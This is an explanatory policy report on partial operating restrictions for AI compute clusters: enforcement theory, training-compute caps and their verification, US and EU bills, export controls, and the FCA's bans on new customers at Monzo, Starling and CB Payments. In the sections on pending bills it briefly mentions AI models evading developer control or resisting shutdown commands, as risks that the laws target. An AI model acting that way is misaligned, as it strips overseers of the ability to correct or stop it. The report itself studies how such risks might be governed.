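# Partial operating restrictions on AI compute facilities

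## What a partial restriction on a compute cluster is

A partial operating restriction is a limit on some of a licensee's activities while the rest continue. A bank supervisor may forbid a bank to take new customers but let it keep its existing accounts. An aviation authority may cap an aircraft maker's monthly output. A government that licensed large AI computing clusters could restrict the companies that run them in similar ways. It could stop a company from signing up new customers, make it turn away a particular customer, or limit the size of the models anyone may train on its machines. The machines would keep running under any of these limits. Some of the limits are orders, and others are promises that the licensee makes and the regulator records.

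### The cluster, its operator and its tenants

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job, usually in one data center. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one of Meta's. Each server held eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each rack held two servers. A pod had 192 racks, or 3,072 chips, and eight pods in the same building made a cluster of about 24,000 chips. Training the largest Llama 3 model used up to 16,000 of these chips at once.

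Developers have practical reasons for putting so many chips in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists fast links between all the chips, maintenance at a single site, and shared memory, which makes a long job less vulnerable to hardware faults. Facilities on this scale also draw too much power and cover too much ground to hide, and that is a large part of their appeal to anyone who wants to regulate AI through its hardware. (Rahman's own question is whether newer methods, which spread a job over many small sites, will weaken that appeal.)

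The operator is the company that runs the cluster and would hold the license. A tenant is a customer that rents computing time on the cluster. The two are often separate companies, but Meta trained Llama 3 on its own machines, and several AI developers have close partnerships with the firms that host them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, argues that rules should also cover an operator's own use, since a company could otherwise escape them by labeling its work internal. A ban on new customers, for example, would not restrict an operator that uses its cluster only for its own work.

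Tenants and operators use the chips for two main kinds of work, training and inference, and the same chips can do either. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Developers usually start with pre-training on an enormous body of text, then do post-training on smaller, more selective material. Both are training because both change the parameters. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question.

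A developer can stop a training run and resume it later with some delay, because training software regularly saves the model's state so that engineers can restart after a fault. When inference stops, people relying on the model lose access to it immediately. A regulator that wants to slow a developer down without hurting the public therefore has good reason to restrict training rather than inference.

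### Between a fine and a suspension

In a 1989 paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the regulation scholar John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's tools in an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Above prosecution, it shuts the plant or suspends the license, and at the top it revokes the license permanently. This example has no step between punishing a company and stopping its operations. But Braithwaite expected the steps to differ between industries and was defending only the pyramid's shape, so a partial restriction fits naturally between prosecution and shutdown.

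He wanted many steps because some agencies have no effective power except to suspend or withdraw a license, a sanction so drastic that they can use it only against the most extraordinary offenses. His example was taking a television station off the air. Companies know this, so the agency's implied threat has "little credibility".

A compute cluster makes the difficulty worse. Heim and colleagues describe a customer base that ranges from individuals and small firms to large corporations and government agencies. A suspension, meaning a temporary order to stop all licensed activity, would cut off all of them for something the operator or a single tenant had done. An operator that hosts software for a hospital or a ministry can reasonably expect never to receive such an order.

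Fines have the opposite weakness, because a company could pay one out of its budget for a computing job and continue the job. Rahman gives the maximum penalty under California's SB 53, a law on developers of the largest models, as $1 million, while Heim and colleagues put the cost of the computing jobs that concern them at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A restriction that stops the job is harder to treat as a business expense.

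Braithwaite also reports a classification of 96 Australian regulators that complicates the case for middle steps. One cluster of agencies, which he named "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. He suggested that the severity of the top sanction might be what keeps companies cooperative at the lower levels of enforcement. One of his examples was the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke a broadcaster's license, so he uses broadcasting as an example both of a threat that isn't credible and of one that works. His data could not show which agencies achieved their goals, and he left open how far a regulator can bluff. The safest reading is that partial restrictions supplement a power to suspend and cannot replace it, because an operator that ignores a cap on training runs has to expect something worse.

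Another advantage of partial restrictions, on Braithwaite's account, is that a regulator can lift them. He drew on work by John Scholz, who modeled enforcement as a repeated game and concluded that the regulator does best by cooperating until the company cheats, retaliating when it does, and forgiving it when it returns to compliance. A regulator can easily forgive a company by lifting a ban on new customers. Braithwaite kept the same sequence in a later summary of his approach, *responsive regulation*, in which the regulator tries milder measures until they fail and lets everyone see that it can go further.

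Heim and colleagues suggest something similar for computing. The operator could turn off the job that causes concern, reduce the number of chips available to a tenant, or slow the tenant's access until an approval arrives, much as a bank holds a suspicious transaction for review. In their scheme, the operator limits the tenant. A license would add a regulator who can limit the operator, which changes who has a motive to cheat.

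### Five kinds of restriction

A ban on new customers limits how many tenants an operator may serve but not how much computing they do, so an existing tenant could double its order the next day unless the ban also froze volumes. The verifier (the regulator, inspector or outside auditor who checks compliance) needs a list of tenants from the day the ban began and the billing and identity records from every day after it, but does not need to know what the tenants are computing. It also needs a rule for deciding whether a new subsidiary of an existing tenant counts as a new customer.

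Heim and colleagues found that operators already collect such records, and that a tenant would find it difficult or impossible to alter the billing data on what hardware it used and for how long. An operator can therefore use the data to monitor a tenant. But under a ban on new customers, the operator has a reason to falsify the billing data, and it produces that data itself. The verifier would have to compare the data with something else, such as payments received or network accounts in use.

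A bar on a named tenant is narrower. It limits the access of one company, or a short list of companies, and leaves the operator's other business untouched. It is simple to carry out because operators routinely revoke accounts. To check compliance, the verifier has to establish that the barred company has not returned under another name or through a reseller, which means tracing who ultimately owns or controls each large customer. Heim and colleagues point to the enhanced checks that banks perform on high-risk clients, which can include commissioned intelligence reports. They think such checks are feasible because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. However, one operator's records will not show what the barred tenant is doing on another operator's chips.

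A training-run cap limits the number of arithmetic operations that may go into any one training run. Inference and any number of smaller runs may continue. This restriction most closely targets what worries people about advanced AI, but it is also the hardest to verify. The verifier must find out how many chips worked together, for how long and how intensively, and whether they were training a model or serving one. Using measurements such as power draw to infer whether chips were training or serving is called workload classification. The verifier must also decide what counts as one run when a developer stops, saves the model and resumes weeks later, possibly with another operator.

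Heim and colleagues observe that the total computing a customer has consumed is an upper bound on any single job it ran. If a tenant's total since it first rented chips is below the cap, none of its runs on the cluster can have broken the cap by itself. Most tenants fall below the cap, so only the jobs of the few whose totals reach it, and the operator's own work, need to be classified.

Added inspection subjects the operator to more scrutiny but does not in itself limit its computing. It becomes an operating restriction when some activity must wait for the inspector, for instance when no large run may start until an auditor has read the plan. Heim and colleagues propose using spot checks for lower-risk activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. The verifier has to check whether the operator gave inspectors the access they were due and whether their findings match what the operator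 and its tenants declared. How deep that access should go is open to dispute. Power readings and chip counts reveal little about a tenant's business, while code and training data reveal nearly everything. Cloud operators do not ordinarily look at tenants' code or data without permission.

A confirmatory action letter is a regulator's letter recording steps that a licensee has agreed to take. The form comes from nuclear regulation and is legally weaker than an order. The letter could record any of the limits above, a repair, or a change of management, so what an inspector must check depends on its wording. An inspector can check a promise to start no run above a stated size until a stated test is complete, but has nothing specific to check if the letter says only that "the operator will improve its oversight of large runs."

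### How to count training compute

The unit for a training-run cap is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. For language models, developers estimate the total with a short formula, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses to compare open models:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. Inference involves only the first step, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

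The largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations per parameter per token by these two numbers gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure that Meta reports. By Rahman's account of the law, this lies between two thresholds already in force, 10^25 in the EU AI Act, above which a general-purpose model must undergo safety evaluations, and 10^26 in California's SB 53. Both thresholds trigger duties, whereas a cap would forbid the run.

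Whoever drafts a cap has to specify which stages of training and which parameters count. Meta's figure covers only pre-training, so a cap on all training would have to add post-training. Mixture-of-experts models raise a larger problem, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* lists one such model, Trinity Large, as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, and 17 trillion training tokens. Counting only active parameters, as the convention requires, gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly counting all of them would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above a 10^25 cap.

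The formula also depends on numbers that the developer supplies. A verifier can calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak achieved (the utilization), and the time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, gives Nvidia's peak figure for the H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^15. Meta achieved 38 to 43% of peak on its largest model, while the much smaller runs in *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%. Operators already record chip counts and hours, so an inspector has a reason to ask questions if the declared model size is badly inconsistent with those records.

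### An example cluster

A hypothetical cluster helps to show what these quantities mean in days. Suppose an operator runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization. Together they deliver 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. This is close to the output of the cluster Meta used, where 16,384 chips at Meta's reported 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second each deliver about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

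| Utilization | FLOP per day | Days to 10^25 | Days to 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the example) | 6.9 × 10^23 | 14.5 | 55 | 145 |
| 56% (as in *Deep Ignorance*) | 9.7 × 10^23 | 10.3 | 39 | 103 |
| 100% (the chips' peak) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.8 | 22 | 58 |

No large run achieves the utilization in the bottom row, but the row is useful to a verifier who knows only the number of chips and does not trust any report of their utilization. If the whole cluster has been available for fewer than 58 days, no run at this precision can have reached 10^26 on it.

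Estimates of this kind are sensitive to their inputs, so published ones are worth recalculating. Heim and colleagues wrote that a 10^26 run would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. By the peak figure above, those chips would deliver about 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator that used the larger number to decide which operators to watch would miss some clusters that could complete the run in the same 90 days.

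A lower cap also requires more frequent inspections. At 40% utilization, the example cluster could finish two runs of 10^25 FLOP between monthly inspections. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, an inspector could visit four times before a run reached it.

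## Laws and bills that could impose such restrictions on AI compute

As of December 2026, no country appears to license AI compute clusters as such. A government that wanted to cap an operator's training runs, or stop it from taking new tenants, would have to rely on a law written for another purpose or pass a new one. The closest laws and bills cover AI models, the companies that develop them, or chips that cross a border.

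The evidence is best for US federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey from mid-November, describes bills on data centers' energy and water use and on the safety of AI models, but none that would license the computing itself. Federal safety programs are mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September is also voluntary.

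### Bills that regulate the data center

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, it would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes AI legislation. The moratorium would limit how many chips operators can add but not how they use the chips they have, so an existing cluster could go on training models of any size.

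An earlier Senate bill, the now-defunct *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came closer to describing a facility that a government could license. It defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, and would have required such data centers to report to a new office in the Commerce Department. At the H100's peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, a data center would need about 100,000 chips to meet the definition, or fewer if the count uses a less precise number format in which the same chips run faster. Meta's cluster of about 24,000 H100s would have fallen below the threshold. So would the example cluster of 20,000 chips, although in 145 days it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which the bill began to regulate models.

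The bill's main sanction also applied to models. After a review of up to 90 days, an Under Secretary of Commerce could prohibit a developer from deploying a model that posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Deploying meant giving access to people outside the company. The developer could have kept training the model and using it in-house.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed something more like a license in April 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the Responsible AI Act, which congressional offices could adopt in whole or in part. The act combines permits based on independent private audits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. A 2024 version would have created an agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, according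 to a press release that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *RTFB*.

Permits and hardware monitoring suit partial restrictions well. An agency can attach conditions to a permit and later tighten or remove them, and hardware monitoring gives it evidence independent of the developer's own reports. Emergency powers are less useful for this purpose if they only allow a shutdown, which is the kind of sanction Braithwaite thought too drastic for ordinary use. A legislator who borrows from the model act should therefore check that the permit office can set and change conditions without declaring an emergency.

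### Emergency limits on a model

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026, contains the most explicit power of this kind in any pending US bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could "suspend or restrict" a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The power to "restrict" would let the Secretary stop one activity and allow the others, for instance by forbidding further training of a model but letting the developer keep serving it to existing users.

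The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis, the restrictions, and the conditions for lifting them. The Secretary would have to lift the restrictions once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

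These provisions suit the forgiving style of enforcement that Braithwaite recommended, because a company under one of these orders would know what it had to do to have the order lifted. The penalties are also much larger than under California's SB 53, at up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored an order for the 145 days of a 10^26-operation run on the example cluster would risk $1.45 billion for a single continuing violation, far more than Heim and colleagues estimate that large computing jobs cost.

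The time limits are short compared with a large training run. In 45 days the example cluster performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of a 10^26 FLOP run. A provisional order would delay such a run by about a month and a half, and Commerce would need its evidence for a final order by then.

The more serious limitation is that the Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A regulator could not meet this test merely by showing that a developer kept unreliable records of its training runs.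 For lesser failings, the bill relies on published safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Other federal agencies could not restrict the model on the same grounds, because the bill makes this procedure the only one.

The bill also applies to developers, defined as companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. An operator that only rents out chips is not a developer. An order against one developer would therefore not restrict the operator's other tenants, but Commerce could not use the same power against an operator that failed to check who its tenants were.

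The bill would license auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a private verification organization whose license the government grants and can revoke. The organization could access unredacted records at any time and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill also resolves one of the drafting questions about training-run caps by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original run, towards the 10^26 total. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, which would be a drawback if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

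The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

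Representative Ted Lieu plans a blunter measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Companies that already had this ability could obey an order more quickly, but the firm's description includes no smaller step that the Secretary could try first.

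European Union law already allows partial limits to be imposed. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties under the Act, or reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules on these models from August 2, 2026. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

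Article 93 also lets the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the matter. This resembles a confirmatory action letter, but the Commission's decision gives the commitments more legal force.

The Commission can restrict a model and its sale in Europe, but Article 93 does not let it order a data center to refuse new tenants or to cap the size of training runs on its machines. A provider could also respond by withdrawing its model from the European market while continuing to train the next one elsewhere.

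### Conditions on exported chips

Of the laws already in force, US export controls come closest to a license for computing hardware. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries needs a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse it or approve it for particular buyers and quantities. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the new rules also included a way to collect a 25% fee from the exporters. The fee does not limit how the chips are used.

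Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released in November. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. So these approvals offer almost no evidence about whether buyers would have followed any conditions.

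A limit on the number of chips also does little to restrict the size of a training run. If Tencent put 150,000 chips in one cluster, with the same speed per chip and 40% utilization as in the example cluster, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 days. Cutting the allocation tenfold would only lengthen the run to about 190 days. To cap training, Commerce would have to write a FLOP limit into the license and find a way to check it in a foreign data center.

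Checking compliance would require inspectors or trustworthy equipment on site. According to press reports in March 2026, a draft rule included possible on-site inspections for the largest orders, which would have turned an export license into something like a continuing license for the data center. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips. Location data can show that a chip has not moved, but not the size of any model it is training.

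Commerce also issued an interim rule on November 16 about Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centers. In Congress, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by permanently banning both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Neither measure would help a regulator restrict an American operator serving American tenants, because nothing is exported.

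Another weakness is that Commerce has the most power over a buyer before the chips ship. Afterwards it can punish the buyer and refuse its next order, but a buyer that already has enough chips may not need more. An operating license, by contrast, would give the government leverage for as long as the facility runs, because the operator could lose the license.

### Two proposals to cap training

The most detailed plan for a training-run cap is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute expects such an AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.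 The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using today's models.

The ban starts well below the amount of computing used to train models that developers have already released. Llama 3.1-405B took 38 times as much computing as the threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A reader who doubts their estimate of the danger will think that such a low threshold sacrifices a great deal.

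They also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, assuming the example cluster's chip speed and utilization.

| FLOP in one run | Effect of exceeding it | 16 chips | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
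|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) | 18 days | 21 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | 5 years | 35 hours | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | Pause (Sanders-Casar bill, as reported) | 50 years | 14.5 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | Developer becomes subject to emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | 495 years | 145 days | 29 days |

The 16-chip limit makes sense as protection for the ban, since a cluster that small would need about five years to break it. It protects the lower threshold much less well, because someone with 16 chips and no inspector could pass 10^22 in under three weeks without asking for approval. The limit also depends on nobody linking many small clusters into one job, a possibility Rahman examined.

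Occasional inspections would be useless for large clusters, because the example cluster could complete a banned run in a day and a half, between visits. Scher and colleagues accept this and would give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms. The inspectors' first job would be to classify workloads.

Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on training alone would not be enough. Citing earlier research, they estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^23 in a little over two years, and the cap would have to fall just as fast to have the same effect. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, and concede that this is controversial and "normally a bad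 idea". A regulator using ordinary operating licenses could not restrict research in this way. It could lower the cap each year, but the cap would eventually cover work that nobody thought worth licensing when the law passed.

Scher and colleagues raise a second difficulty that applies to every partial restriction. A country that decides to break the agreement can do so quickly because it still has its chips. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a violator by a decade or more. Their proposal leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing models, and relies on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter violations. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI project. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. No government has adopted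 it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The pause reportedly applies from 10^25 operations, but the sponsors' short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers only to "advanced AI development" and gives no figure.

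The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence is much harder to check than its pause. An inspector can estimate operations from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but cannot tell from a chip whether a model has exceeded human ability. The definition of superintelligence has also shifted. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, while the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers systems that exceed it across most domains. Some existing models might already meet the first definition, depending on how broad the range has to be.

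The bill's penalties are at the top of Braithwaite's pyramid: up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to resist shutdown commands, which would be a remedy short of destroying the model. But the sponsors' summary lists no smaller penalty for a developer that overshoots the limit by a few percent through poor accounting. A department with only the largest penalties would probably hesitate to use them for such a violation. The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass before the November elections, and a president who opposes such oversight could still veto it in the new Congress.

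### The right to compute

The opposing movement wants the law to presume that people may use computers as they like. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has published a *Right to Compute Act* that treats owning and using computing resources as part of the rights to property and free expression. The act would require any state restriction on using them for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana enacted a version in 2025.

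There is a reasonable case for this rule. Computing is useful for almost everything, and most people who use a large cluster have nothing to do with dangerous AI. A limit on hardware burdens them before anyone has done any harm. ALEC's examples of compelling interests mostly concern specific problems, such as fraud, harmful deepfakes, and noise or other nuisances from data centers, so the state would usually act against the conduct rather than the hardware. The template also mentions technology leaders' warnings that some uses of powerful computers pose high risks to public safety. Its list of compelling interests does not include those risks, but the list is open-ended, and a court could add preventing mass casualties without much difficulty.

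The law would cover operating licenses. Its definition of government action includes a "condition", "test" or "permit" that restricts the use of computing by its owner or the owner's "invitees", which probably includes tenants. However, the law binds only state and local bodies and does not override federal law, so it would not affect a federal license for clusters. A state that had enacted the template would have to defend each restriction.

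A bar on a named tenant would be the easiest to defend, because the state could present evidence about that tenant and the operator's other customers would lose nothing. A ban on all new customers would be harder to defend, because it would also turn away customers the state has no complaint against. The state would need to show that the operator's customer checks had failed so badly that it could not safely admit anyone new until it fixed them.

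A training-run cap would be the hardest restriction to justify with evidence. The state would have to show that the cap was demonstrably necessary, and a challenger could quote Scher and colleagues, who support a cap but acknowledge that little is known about which scale of training is dangerous. The challenger would also argue that testing a finished model is less restrictive than forbidding someone to train it. The state's best reply, also from Scher and colleagues, is that once a dangerous model exists, the government has to control its use as well, which requires more invasive measures. That reply is persuasive for a cap close to the scale of the largest existing models, but it would be much weaker for a cap at 10^24, which developers have already passed many times without catastrophe.

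Added inspections that only require the operator to open its records might not be subject to the test, because they do not restrict what anyone computes. An inspection that must take place before a run can start does restrict computing, so the state would have to justify the delay. A confirmatory action letter is even safer, since the operator has agreed to its terms. But operators usually agree because they expect an order if they refuse. If a court would strike down the order, an operator with good lawyers has little reason to sign.

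A full suspension is the hardest restriction to justify under this rule. Under ALEC's definition, an interest is compelling only if the state cannot achieve it "through less restrictive means", so an operator facing a shutdown could argue that a cap, or a ban on one tenant, would have been enough. A state with a right-to-compute law that still wanted to regulate clusters would have good reason to try partial restrictions first and record how they failed.

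## Bans on new customers: Monzo, Starling and Coinbase's UK payments firm

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks and payment firms, has imposed three well-documented bans on new customers. It imposed them on the app-based bank Monzo in August 2020; on CB Payments, a British company owned by the crypto exchange Coinbase, in October 2020; and on Monzo's competitor Starling in September 2021. Each ban covered only high-risk customers, meaning those more likely to launder money or commit fraud. All three firms stayed open and kept growing, and each broke its ban thousands of times.

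### A limit that the firm applies for

A British bank needs a permission under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and section 55L of the Act lets the FCA attach requirements to it. The FCA can do this on its own initiative, but it often agrees on the terms with the firm and then invites the firm to apply for the restriction. People in the industry call the result a voluntary requirement, or VREQ. In the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on CB Payments, the regulator explains that agreement is efficient and lets the firm point out practical difficulties before the wording is final. (CB Payments is an electronic money firm rather than a bank, so its VREQ rested on a parallel rule, regulation 8 of the Electronic Money Regulations 2011.)

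Once the FCA grants the application, the requirement is mandatory and the FCA can fine the firm for breaking it. A VREQ starts with the firm's consent, like a confirmatory action letter, but has the legal force of an order. The consent isn't entirely voluntary, since a firm that refuses can expect the FCA to consider imposing the same terms anyway. A firm that has consented also has less excuse for a breach. When the FCA fined Monzo, it pointed out that the bank had known the terms in advance and that the FCA was entitled to rely on the bank to comply.

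### Monzo

Monzo grew from about 250,000 customers in early 2017 to 5.8 million in February 2022, partly by making it very easy to open an account. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo did not verify personal customers' addresses for most of the period between October 2018 and August 2020. Some customers gave Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own business address. By default, the bank rated new personal customers "No Identified Risk".

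From August 5, 2020, Monzo could no longer accept or process "new or additional account applications" from high-risk customers, including those who already banked with it. Existing high-risk customers could keep their accounts, and Monzo could still open accounts for anyone who wasn't high-risk. Because Monzo had no clear definition of a high-risk customer, the VREQ defined the term in 19 sub-requirements, each listing activities or characteristics that the bank had to treat as high-risk. For some of these, Monzo could still accept the customer if it took extra steps first and documented its reasons.

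This design was awkward because Monzo could obey the restriction only by telling risky customers from ordinary ones, and the FCA had imposed it because Monzo was bad at that. The 19 sub-requirements made the task easier by replacing a general judgment with particular facts to check, such as whether an applicant's device was already linked to two other customers. But from the first day, Monzo still needed software and staff to check those facts.

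Later in August, the FCA required Monzo to appoint a "skilled person", an outside reviewer who examines a firm and reports the findings. The reviewer had to assess Monzo's controls against financial crime, recommend improvements, and test whether the bank made them. The tasks listed in the notice did not include checking whether Monzo was obeying the ban, which the FCA left to Monzo itself.

Between August 2020 and the end of June 2022, Monzo opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the ban. Of these, 26,325 were for high-risk customers, and the other 6,714 were for customers for whom the bank had not taken or documented the extra steps. The FCA's press release gave a different figure, "over 34,000 high-risk customers", which appears to come from an estimate by Monzo. The bank had opened 167,444 accounts after failing to apply some of its new controls or applying them to incorrect information,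 and it estimated that 34,262 high-risk customers may have joined as a result. This estimate overlaps with the 26,325 accounts, so the two figures cannot be added together.

The notice gives no total for the accounts Monzo opened while the ban applied, so we can't calculate what share of them broke it. The 26,325 accounts equal about 0.45% of Monzo's customers in February 2022. The share of new accounts was presumably higher, since many of those customers had joined before the ban.

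Some causes were mundane. Monzo failed to screen people who had already begun an application when the ban started. It also missed some reopened accounts and customers under 18, accepted certain addresses that the VREQ defined as high-risk, and took on businesses without properly assessing their industry's risks. Staff also made mistakes.

The FCA learned of the breaches from Monzo. After reporting the first one, Monzo wrote in February 2021 that it had found no systemic problem and was confident in its controls. More breaches followed, and in June the bank promised a "top-to-bottom" review. It sent the FCA the results on September 6, 2021, thirteen months after the ban began. Most of the new problems identified in the review had caused further breaches.

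At the FCA's request, Monzo then looked for the root causes and hired a law firm to investigate. The lawyers found that it was sometimes unclear who was accountable for parts of the ban, and that some key employees, including people responsible for testing the controls, did not know what the ban required. They also blamed how quickly Monzo had introduced the controls, and thought it should have asked the FCA about unclear provisions instead of relying on its own interpretation.

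The FCA relaxed the ban in stages. In December 2021, two months after it had complained about the scale of the breaches, it let Monzo use an improved risk assessment tool on half of its new personal applications, and in June 2023 it extended this to all of them. Monzo met the skilled person's last recommendation in November 2024, and the FCA lifted the remaining requirements on February 26, 2025, more than four and a half years after it had imposed them. The £21.1 million fine that followed in July also covered the weak controls that had led to the ban.

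### Starling and CB Payments

Starling accepted a similar ban on September 17, 2021, with 20 sub-requirements. It opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 customers in breach of the ban, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). These are the largest numbers of the three cases, although Starling had only about 3.6 million customers in 2023.

Starling noticed the first problem in July 2022, ten months into the ban. One of its controls had stopped updating, and 294 people whom the bank had removed over financial crime concerns had opened new accounts. The bank had already filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them. Starling fixed the fault within a day but waited about a month before telling the FCA. Its compliance staff then began a wider review. By December they had found thousands more accounts and established that the bank had never set up a formal program to monitor the ban.

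An outside consultancy later reported that several senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for the ban, and that nobody had told the engineers changing the bank's systems about it. Some internal reporting was about how to get the ban reduced or removed rather than how well it was working. Starling started daily compliance tests in January 2023 and fully automated them by the end of May, after which breaches fell sharply. But it did not report a month without a breach until April 2024, two years and seven months after the ban began. The ban was still in force when the FCA fined the bank that September.

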